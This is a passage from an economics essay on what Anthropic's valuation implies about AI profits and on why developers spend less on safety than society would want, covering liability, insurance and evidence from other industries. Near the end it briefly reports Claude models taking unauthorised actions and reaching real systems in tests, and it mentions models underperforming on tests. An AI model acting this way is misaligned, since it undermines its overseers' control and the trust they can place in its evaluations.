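With a required return of 10 percent and growth of 3 percent, this comes to $122.5 billion a year. But Anthropic is still making an operating loss once all its costs are included, so a later start is more realistic. If investors receive nothing for the first ten years, the first profit must be larger by a factor of (1 + r)^10:

$1.75 trillion × 0.07 × 1.10^10 = $318 billion

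The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The last three columns divide the 2037 profit by what AI adds to world output in that year. World output is about $120 trillion now and would reach roughly $200 trillion by 2037 if it grew by 5 percent a year in dollar terms.

| Required return and growth | Yearly profit if it starts in 2027 | Yearly profit if it starts in 2037 | Share if AI adds 1% to output | Share if AI adds 5% | Share if AI adds 20% |
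|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 4% | $70 billion | $151 billion | 7.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 10% and 3% | $123 billion | $318 billion | 16% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 12% and 3% | $158 billion | $489 billion | 24% | 4.9% | 1.2% |

These capture shares are approximate. World output leaves out consumer surplus, so the true shares could be lower. But producing the extra output uses resources, and subtracting their cost would raise the shares. Any profit Anthropic pays out before 2037 would reduce the profit it needs later.

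Other analysts arrive at profits of a similar size. Damodaran assumes an operating margin of just over 27 percent, which would mean about $275 billion of pre-tax operating profit in 2036. The research firm New Constructs calculated that a $2 trillion valuation requires profits twice Nvidia's by 2035, or about $240 billion based on Nvidia's last fiscal year (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). New Constructs values Anthropic at $144 billion, and differs from Damodaran mainly in doubting that the company can earn such profits.

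The table shows only Anthropic's share. If Anthropic ends up with a third of all developers' combined profits, the industry's share is three times as high. In the middle row, developers would together keep 48 percent of AI's contribution if AI adds 1 percent to output, about 10 percent if it adds 5 percent, and 2.4 percent if it adds 20 percent.

The first of these is far above the historical range of 1 to 10 percent, and the second is at the top of it. If AI developers keep 3 percent, as ordinary innovators do, and the share price is right, AI should add about 16 percent to world output. But the share price could be wrong. On Nordhaus's figures, dot-com investors overpaid by a factor of 14 even if they were right about the technology.

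### A large share of a little or a small share of a lot

In August 2025, investors valued OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic at less than $1 trillion in total. Smith took this and the modest price-to-earnings ratios of listed AI companies as a sign that investors expected competition to limit profits. Anthropic alone is now worth more than $1 trillion. Its amended prospectus gives an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion for the third quarter, and its valuation is about 175 times that profit annualized. By Smith's reasoning, investors now expect enormous growth in profits, though they may still expect strong competition in a much larger market.

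A valuation can't show which they believe, because profit is the capture share multiplied by the total benefit:

- 16 percent of $2 trillion is about $320 billion.
- 3.2 percent of $10 trillion is about $320 billion.
- 0.8 percent of $40 trillion is about $320 billion.

An investor would pay the same price for Anthropic in all three cases, and the company would have the same profit to compete for. Everyone else would be 20 times better off in the third case than in the first, or slightly more after subtracting the developer's profit. Damodaran makes the same point about revenue, writing that Anthropic's value depends on how large the market becomes and how much of it the company wins. His forecasts for its 2036 revenue range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

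The price could also be an average of very different outcomes. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argues that the share sale makes sense only if Anthropic is about to win a race to build a godlike superintelligence. The table suggests that Anthropic need not win, since 0.8 percent of AI's contribution would be enough to justify the price if AI adds 20 percent to world output. But some investors may be betting on such a win. If Anthropic has a 90 percent chance of being worth New Constructs' $144 billion and a 10 percent chance of winning, winning must be worth $16.2 trillion to produce an average of $1.75 trillion. At the middle row's rates, Anthropic would then earn $2.9 trillion in 2037, or 29 percent of AI's contribution if AI adds 5 percent to output.

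Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubts that anyone can forecast these profits, because nobody knows what the AI industry will look like even five years from now. He argues that the inputs to such a valuation usually matter far more than the mathematics. The required profit in 2037 more than triples between the top and bottom rows of the table, although nothing about AI has changed.

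The prices of other assets could help to distinguish how much value investors expect AI to create from the share they expect developers to keep. If investors expected AI to add 20 percent to world output and developers to keep little of it, they should also be bidding up companies that will use AI and the land and electricity it needs. If they expected AI to add much less and developers to keep most of it, developers' stock prices should rise while those other assets gain little.

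## Why safety spending pays developers less than it pays society

Safety spending can make a developer's product more reliable, give rivals a method to copy, prevent harm to outsiders or protect the developer's own business. The developer captures a different share of each benefit, from almost none to all of it, so it may spend heavily on some safety work and neglect other work that is worth just as much to society.

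### Who gains from safety work

Customers pay for reliability. A law firm will pay more for a model that invents fewer court cases, and it may switch to a rival if the model's errors embarrass it in court. Losing profit to a rival hurts the developer but not society, so the developer's incentive to prevent such errors can even be too strong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that markets give companies a fair incentive to prevent accidents that hurt their own customers, but a much weaker one to prevent large accidents that hurt other people.

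Rivals can copy safety methods. A developer that invents a better test for dangerous abilities can use it, but earns nothing when competitors do the same. It may still gain indirectly. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage its business even if its own models were not to blame. Giving a method away could therefore help its inventor by stopping a careless rival from causing such an incident, but each developer would prefer the others to pay for inventing it.

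People who never bought the product pay nothing when a developer protects them. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call harm to these people a typical market failure. In their example, someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, and the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. Companies have the least reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. Leading developers have adopted some safety measures voluntarily, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well these work in the long term.

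A developer gets the full benefit of protecting its own business. Companies selling shares must disclose threats to their business, and Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to them. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus to cover them.

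The table compares two made-up projects. Each costs $20 million and is worth $100 million to society.

| Benefit ($ million) | Share the developer keeps | Fewer errors in legal work: society | Fewer errors in legal work: developer | Tests for help with weapons: society | Tests for help with weapons: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 30% | 60 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Methods rivals can copy | 10% | 10 | 1 | 30 | 3 |
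| Harm avoided to outsiders | 5% | 20 | 1 | 60 | 3 |
| Protection of the developer's business | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 30 | 100 | 16 |

The developer pays for the legal work but rejects the weapons tests. It would keep 23 percent of the two projects' combined benefits, which is more than their combined cost, so someone who knew only that average would wrongly expect it to approve both. If the developer stood to lose 50 percent more in a disaster, its benefit from the weapons tests would rise to $15 million, just enough to cover their cost.

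### A $1 billion measure against a $1 trillion disaster

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. Society's expected loss falls from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the measure is worth ten times its cost. A developer that considers only its own losses makes a different calculation:

developer's gain = cut in risk × stake

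Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost the developer $50 billion, the measure is worth only $0.5 billion to the developer, so it won't buy it. The developer would buy the measure if it stood to lose more than $100 billion.

The main argument that high capture favours safety is that it gives developers a larger financial stake. If a developer's products will bring society $1 trillion of benefits, the developer's stake is $50 billion if it captures 5 percent and $150 billion if it captures 15 percent. At the higher share, it may fund safety work that it would refuse at the lower one. But the incentive depends on the amount of profit, so a small share of a larger total would do just as well.

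In practice, a developer also chooses how much to spend on safety. The next table assumes that each additional $1 billion halves the remaining risk and that the disaster would wipe out the developer's whole stake.

| Who decides | Loss it counts | Smallest cut in risk worth $1 billion | Spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $50 billion | 2 percentage points | $0 | 2% |
| Developer | $150 billion | 0.67 points | $1 billion | 1% |
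| Developer | $500 billion | 0.2 points | $3 billion | 0.25% |
| Society | $1 trillion | 0.1 points | $4 billion | 0.125% |

Raising the amount a developer stands to lose from $50 billion to $150 billion halves the risk. If a developer stands to lose half of what society would lose, it does most of what society would want.

Some developers may already have stakes this large. At Anthropic's first-day valuation of $1.75 trillion, a disaster would have to destroy only about 6 percent of the company's value for the first $1 billion of safety spending to be worthwhile. But part of that valuation rests on the hope of winning the market, so a safety measure that delays a release costs the company more than the measure's budget.

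What a developer stands to lose also limits what it will pay to prevent much larger disasters. Society should be willing to pay up to $1 trillion to cut the risk of a $100 trillion disaster by one percentage point, but Anthropic's shareholders would gain at most $17.5 billion from the same cut.

Developers may also refuse measures that would benefit them as a group. If a disaster would cost three developers $50 billion each, the $1 billion measure is worth $1.5 billion to them together but only $0.5 billion to each, so none would pay for it alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that overconfident founders may underestimate the danger, and that the prospect of a government rescue can make a company less careful.

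### Everyday errors and the firms that buy models

A developer can recover some of what it spends on preventing everyday errors by charging more for a safer model. Tsoy models this, leaving catastrophes aside. One provider sells access to a model to several competing firms, which in Tsoy's example are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies face penalties and reputational damage from such accidents, while the provider faces neither directly.

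The companies act in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per sale, before the provider's fee, is:

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the agency adds. The constant a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, and b measures the accident costs that training can reduce. The exponent β sets how quickly those reducible costs fall. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves them.

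The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit an agency's work less well than the agency's own data. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help an agency as much as 100 of its own, but the provider's examples help every agency at once.

Each agency has a target level of training and does whatever the provider leaves undone. If the target is 500 examples and the provider's work is equivalent to 100, the agency adds 400. If the provider raises its contribution to 200, the agency adds 300. The provider's extra work saves the agencies money, but it makes the chatbots no safer until the provider's total exceeds the equivalent of 500 examples.

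The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the gain. Suppose another $1 million of training would be worth $200,000 to each of ten agencies, or $2 million in total. If bargaining gives the provider 40 percent of that, its fees would rise by only $800,000, which is less than the training costs, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off paying for it together, but each one negotiates alone, after the provider has decided whether to do it.

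The agencies, by contrast, invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its competitors, which is business stealing. Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency values a reduction in its own costs more than the whole industry does, by a factor of:

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

Here m is the number of agencies, and γ measures how similar their services are, from 0 to 1. With five agencies and a γ of 0.5, the factor is 2.3. If β is also 0.5, each agency aims for 76 percent more safety training than would maximize the industry's profit.

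That extra training may still be good for customers. If we count customers' gains from lower prices as well as the companies' profits, the five agencies aim for about 4 percent too little training. They would aim for too much if their services were more alike, with a γ of 0.8. Neither comparison includes uncompensated harm to customers.

In this model, the effect of low capture on safety depends on why capture is low. A provider with little bargaining power keeps less of the gain from each improvement, so it tends to invest less. A rival's offer also lowers a provider's fees, but by the same amount however safe the provider's own model is. The reward for making the model safer therefore doesn't change, and safety investment stays the same. This holds only while the provider earns enough to stay in business.

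The type of fee also affects a provider's incentive to spend on safety. A charge per token discourages agencies from using the model, while a flat subscription does not. In the five-agency example, a provider that charges per token collects about 14 percent less of the gain from safer models than one that charges a subscription. Anthropic relies mostly on usage-based charges, so its incentive may be relatively weak.

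### Liability and companies that cannot pay

The law can make developers pay for harm to outsiders. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

In Tsoy's model, the way the law divides a given amount of liability between the provider and the agencies doesn't affect safety investment, provided the companies can bargain over both fees and how much training each agency does. If a new law moved 30 percent of accident costs to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match. Increasing the total liability leads to more investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may mainly make the business less profitable, which would lead companies to invest less.

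This assumes that companies can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined what happens when they can't. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and L the harm. Society wants to minimise:

x + p(x) × L

A company with assets of y can lose no more than those assets, so under strict liability it minimises:

x + p(x) × (L or y, whichever is smaller)

A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In Shavell's larger example, an electricity company with $100 million considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. It may build one that society would be better off without, and spend too little on making it safe.

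A developer would pay damages out of the same assets it would lose if its business failed, so liability adds little to its incentive to prevent the very worst disasters. The table shows this for a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in assets.

| Harm to outsiders | Developer's loss without liability | Developer's loss with full liability | Added by liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1 billion |
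| $30 billion | $5 billion | $35 billion | $30 billion |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $50 billion | Nothing |

In the last row, the disaster ends the business anyway, and no court can take more than the developer has. Liability is most useful for accidents that do serious damage but leave the company able to pay.

Higher capture extends that range because a more profitable developer has more to pay with. With the $131 billion it held when it filed its prospectus, Anthropic could compensate victims of a very large accident. Future profits are less dependable because victims can benefit from them only if the business survives or someone will buy it, and a catastrophe could prevent both.

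Small companies that build products on AI models have much less to lose. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to AI legal services, many of which come from young companies with limited funds. These companies' terms of service also often limit what a customer can claim. If such a company has $2 million and causes $50 million of harm, it cannot compensate victims for at least $48 million of that. It then matters a lot whether the law also holds the model's developer responsible. Shavell suggests extending liability to parties that have money and some control over the company that caused the harm.

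A negligence rule can work better than strict liability when a developer's assets are limited. Suppose a developer has $60 billion, which it could lose only through the courts, and is considering the $1 billion measure that cuts the risk of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. Under strict liability, the measure reduces its expected payment by $0.6 billion, so it declines. If courts instead treat the measure as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it owes nothing even if the disaster happens. This saves $1.2 billion in expected payments, so the developer adopts the measure. A developer needs $50 billion at stake to adopt it under the negligence rule, compared with $100 billion under strict liability.

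Under a negligence rule, developers who take reasonable care pay nothing for the risk that remains, so they may still build models that society would be better off without. Courts also need to know what reasonable care is. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with general-purpose AI. Harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread across developers, application builders, the organisations that deploy AI and its users.

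### Insurance and minimum standards

Insurance can make a company pay in advance for harm that exceeds its assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. Insurance for $500,000 costs $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful the person is, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 in premiums, compared with only $100 in expected liability without insurance.

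Insurance can make the $1 billion measure worth buying for the developer, even if the policy covers only a tenth of the harm. Suppose a developer with a $50 billion stake must buy $100 billion of cover against the $1 trillion disaster. A fair premium is $2 billion at a 2 percent risk and $1 billion at a 1 percent risk. By cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, the measure saves $1 billion in premiums and protects nearly $0.5 billion of the developer's own expected value, which together exceed the measure's cost.

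The calculation works only if the insurer can judge the developer's safety. If it can't, the premium stays at $2 billion and the developer declines the measure, as it did without insurance. For smaller accidents that the policy covers in full, the developer would have less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured. The safety of AI models is difficult to judge. Bengio and colleagues note that test results don't reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, and that in experiments, models have sometimes performed below their abilities on tests.

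Companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A government that wants developers to carry such insurance will probably have to require it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, would cover the few leading developers. A developer could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only that developer. The shared insurer could fund safety research that no single developer would pay for, because the insurer would benefit whenever one policyholder copied a method from another.

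Cristian Trout, who wrote the proposal, works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to meet formal requirements instead of reducing risk. After a very large disaster, an insurer that couldn't pay a $1 trillion claim would also be as judgment-proof as the developer.

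Governments could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. This keeps out companies with little to lose, but it also keeps out some that should be allowed to operate. Shavell describes chemical plants that could cause millions of dollars of damage but have expected losses of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily pay for the expected harm. The best requirement is therefore lower than the full harm a company might cause. But when insurers can't observe how careful companies are, an asset requirement may work better than compulsory insurance.

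Safety standards avoid the problem of limited assets by requiring precautions before a company can operate. They depend on the regulator knowing which precautions work, and companies that comply still don't pay for the remaining risk. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for either the provider's AI model or the agencies' products never reduces total safety investment. A moderate standard for the provider can raise the industry's profit by forcing the provider to do training that the agencies wanted but failed to fund jointly. An overly strict standard could make agencies stop using the AI model or drive the provider out of the market.

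### How much society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated the best level of safety spending for society as a whole. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person.

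The full model weighs the value of these lives against what people give up by consuming less. In the model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction, and spending beforehand reduces it. Jones used the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Central value | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Part of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
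| Part of that removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Time until the risk arrives | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |

With the central values, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level would be 5.9 percent. These figures exclude future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the central result to 29.5 percent of GDP.

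Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent.

The many zeros come from cases in which the risk is small or hard to reduce. With the central values, the first dollar of safety spending brings roughly $3 of benefit. If the extinction risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, that dollar would bring about 30 cents and would not be worth spending. The result depends heavily on how well safety spending works, which Jones assumed rather than measured. The 1 percent risk he assumed is low compared with the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers he cites, which was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. When Jones allowed for risks of up to 10 percent, the average result rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

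As a rough check, Jones points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. He acknowledges that the comparison has many limits and that 4 percent was not necessarily the right amount.

Developers could not afford to spend one percent of American GDP on safety. That is roughly $290 billion a year, more than two and a half times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at their third-quarter pace. Their own financial stakes would not give them reason to spend that much either. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, about 2,000 times Anthropic's first-day valuation. Jones concludes that AI companies' actions have huge effects on others and that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He raises the possibility of taxing AI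 chips to fund safety research.

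## Whether more profitable firms spend more on safety

Studies of banks and airlines mostly support the idea that firms with more to lose take fewer risks. Evidence from vehicle inspection and structural biology shows how competition can lower standards. Among AI developers, profit has so far explained little of the difference in safety. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were losing money, yet both received better safety grades than Google DeepMind and Meta, which could draw on some of the world's largest profits.

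### Banks with valuable licences

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that losing protection from competition had made American banks more reckless. A bank's licence is worth more when the law limits competition, and the owners lose that value if the bank fails. For decades, state laws restricted where banks could open branches. Banks lost much of their protection as states relaxed these laws and other financial companies entered the business. About 200 insured banks a year failed in 1988 and 1989, compared with a handful in a typical year of the 1950s.

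Suppose safe lending would earn a bank's owners $2 million, while a gamble has an even chance of earning them $10 million or bankrupting the bank. Deposit insurance pays the depositors if the bank fails, so the owners lose only the licence. They prefer the gamble if:

0.5 × $10 million − 0.5 × licence value > $2 million

They will therefore gamble if the licence is worth less than $6 million.

Keeley studied about 150 of the largest American bank holding companies, using data from 1970 to 1986. He took the ratio of a bank's market value to the book value of its assets as a sign of how valuable its protected position was. This ratio fell where states relaxed their rules. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital as a cushion against losses. They also paid lower interest on large certificates of deposit, which insurance did not fully cover, so buyers apparently considered these banks safer.

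The interest rates are stronger evidence than the capital figures because Keeley measured capital at market value. A rise in a bank's share price would therefore increase both its capital and its ratio, even if its managers behaved as before.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, replied that this reasoning covers competition for deposits but ignores competition for borrowers, who also choose how much risk to take. For example, a business that borrows $100 can choose between a safe project that returns $120 and a risky one that has an 80 percent chance of returning $123 and otherwise returns nothing.

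| Repayment the bank demands | Borrower's gain from the safe project | Borrower's expected gain from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | $15 | $14.40 |
| $112 | $8 | $8.80 |

A bank with little competition can charge higher interest rates, but this leads borrowers to prefer riskier projects, which makes the bank less safe. Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2006) tested this in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, using about 2,500 American banks and a second sample from 134 countries. They found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, pointed out that the lower interest rates that competition brings also leave a bank with less income to absorb defaults. In their model, adding competitors can make banks safer up to a point and riskier beyond it.

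The banking evidence is relevant to AI because deposit insurance shifts a failed bank's losses to other people, and much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would also fall on outsiders. But a bank that lends cautiously keeps its licence, whereas a cautious AI developer can lose its position to a faster rival. A valuable position could therefore give a developer reason to hurry as well as to be careful. Boyd and De Nicoló's reply is also relevant, because a dominant developer that charged application firms more would leave them with less money for checking the model's work.

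### Airline profits and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's operating margin with its accidents and less serious incidents the following year, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the low profits. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, and the relationship was stronger for smaller airlines.

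A profitable airline could be safer because it has more future income to protect, or because it has more cash for maintenance and training. The stronger result for smaller airlines fits the cash explanation better, since small companies usually find it harder to borrow through a bad year, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

Lower profits across the airline industry did not necessarily make flying more dangerous. Accident rates continued to fall in the 1980s, after the United States removed controls on fares and routes in 1978. Better aircraft and regulators' power to ground planes may have outweighed any pressure to cut costs.

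Shortage of cash is a weak explanation for low safety spending at today's leading AI developers. Anthropic had $131 billion when it filed its prospectus, and investors have funded OpenAI's losses. Airlines get quicker feedback on safety than AI developers do, because crashes kill paying customers and destroy expensive aircraft. Enough crashes have happened for researchers to compare airlines. An AI developer could neglect catastrophic risks for years without any visible effect on its accident record.

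### Inspectors who want to keep their customers

Competition can lower safety if customers prefer the less safe service. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, but the pollution from a car that should have failed harms everyone else.

Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which helps explain the leniency. The state capped the price of a test, so garages had little scope to compete on price. The researchers could not see how much each car polluted on the road, but they could compare pass rates for similar cars at different garages.

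AI developers face the same temptation when a safeguard annoys customers. A security company may switch to a rival model if its current one keeps refusing to examine malicious code, and the developer could respond by loosening the restriction for everyone. The comparison fits reliability less well, because customers do want fewer errors. It is also limited because developers' prices aren't capped, so they have other ways to win a sale.

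The study may apply even better to the companies that test AI models. If a developer can choose its own evaluator, an evaluator that reports problems may lose the contract. More competition among evaluators would then increase the pressure to report good results, unless someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

### Important proteins and hurried science

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein studied whether more valuable scientific projects attract more competition and produce lower-quality work as a result. They used the Protein Data Bank, where researchers publish the three-dimensional structures of proteins. It suits this question unusually well because each entry includes objective measures of quality, such as how finely the data resolve the structure and how well the proposed model fits them. The database also records when each team collected its data and deposited its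 result.

Hill and Stein measured how promising a project was by predicting its citations from information available before anyone had solved the structure. Projects with higher predicted citations attracted more competing teams. Those teams finished faster and produced lower-quality structures.

To check whether important proteins are just harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which ran large programmes to solve many structures and cared less about publishing first. The links between a project's promise, its speed and its quality were weaker for these groups, which suggests that competition for credit caused at least part of the decline in quality.

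Suppose a team has a usable result, and another month of work would add 5 percent to the value of its paper. Each rival team has a 3 percent chance of publishing during that month, in which case the first team would lose half its credit. Each rival therefore adds 1.5 percentage points to the expected loss from waiting. With three rivals, the expected loss is 4.5 percent, which is less than the gain, so the team keeps working. A fourth rival raises the loss to 6 percent, and the team publishes.

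Doubling the protein's importance doubles both the gain from better work and the loss from coming second, so a team facing the same rivals makes the same decision. Greater importance changes the decision by attracting a fourth team. A larger prize in AI might attract fewer new competitors, since few companies can afford a frontier training run, though it could bring in more money for the existing ones.

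These scientists hurried even though losing a race did them only modest harm. A separate paper by Hill and Stein, *Scooped!*, found that losing teams received about 20 percent fewer citations. An AI developer may have much more to lose by being late. On the other hand, a poor protein structure doesn't endanger the public, other scientists can improve it later, and the team that published it has no business to lose in a catastrophe. Of these studies, the protein study gives the most direct evidence that a larger prize can lower quality, but it does not test whether a larger stake would have made the teams more careful.

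### What AI developers disclose

Nobody can yet run the tests used on banks and airlines on AI developers, because no frontier developer publishes a safety budget in dollars. Summaries of Anthropic's prospectus list about $9.7 billion for research computing in the first half of 2026, but no total for safety. The available information is hard to compare because it covers different things at different companies.

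| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure |
| Computing power for safety research | About 6% of research computing in one week of July 2026 | 20% of its 2023 supply pledged; no public figure for delivery | No public figure |
| Staff | More than 100 people moving to safety and security, on top of dozens already moved | About 16 people on long-term risks in August 2024, according to a former employee | No comparable figure |

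Anthropic's 6 percent comes from a study of how it used its computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026. The share was about 12 percent within research that AI systems carried out, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose to report computing power partly because outsiders could verify it more easily than most other inputs.

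If that week was typical and computing cost the same for safety research as for other research, safety research's share of the $9.7 billion would be 6 percent, or $582 million. That is about 3.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the same six months. The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing its safety filters use. The comparable share in the illustrative baseline of Gan's racing model is 9 percent.

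IT之家 also reports that, according to the company, safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. Staff could therefore be putting a lot of work into safety even if its share of computing power is low. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers using its internal data. Until other developers publish the same measure, nobody can tell whether 6 percent is high or low for the industry.

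OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, which was to spend four years learning how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Because the pledge didn't cover computing power secured later, it would amount to only 2 percent of OpenAI's total once that total had grown tenfold.

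The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. His sources were anonymous, but their account agrees with Leike's.

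OpenAI's sales were rising fast at the time, which can make safety research more expensive. If a developer pays $2 an hour for a chip and has no better use for it, an hour of safety research on that chip costs $2. If customers would pay $5 for the same hour of chip time, using it for research costs the developer $5 in lost income. A company short of chips may therefore cut safety research because its products are selling well.

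In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on long-term AI risks there had also dropped, from about 30 to 16. OpenAI might count more people, because teams that work on misuse and everyday product safety also do safety work. Every safety headcount, including Olson's, has this problem of definition.

Publications show what developers study better than how much they spend. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Few or none dealt with the dangers of many AI systems interacting, whereas much of the research on training models with human feedback also helps improve products. This pattern is consistent with companies profiting more from some kinds of safety work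 than from others, although researchers' own interests could also produce it. The published papers also leave out results that companies keep private.

### Anthropic's decision to wait

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic gave a clearer sign of what it will sacrifice for safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic may wait longer if it is unhappy with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

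Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) reports that dozens of Anthropic technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that build and run the models, and that more than 100 others were following.

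Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but Anthropic had paused some training earlier in the year after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests, and a fourth incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

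Launching a model six weeks late would reduce its lifetime revenue by about 31 percent if it loses value at the rate of a typical frontier version on OpenRouter and rivals don't wait. Amodei calls Anthropic's delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No estimate of Anthropic's lost revenue is public. Amodei expects continuing smaller-scale research to make up some of the delay, though far from all of it, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

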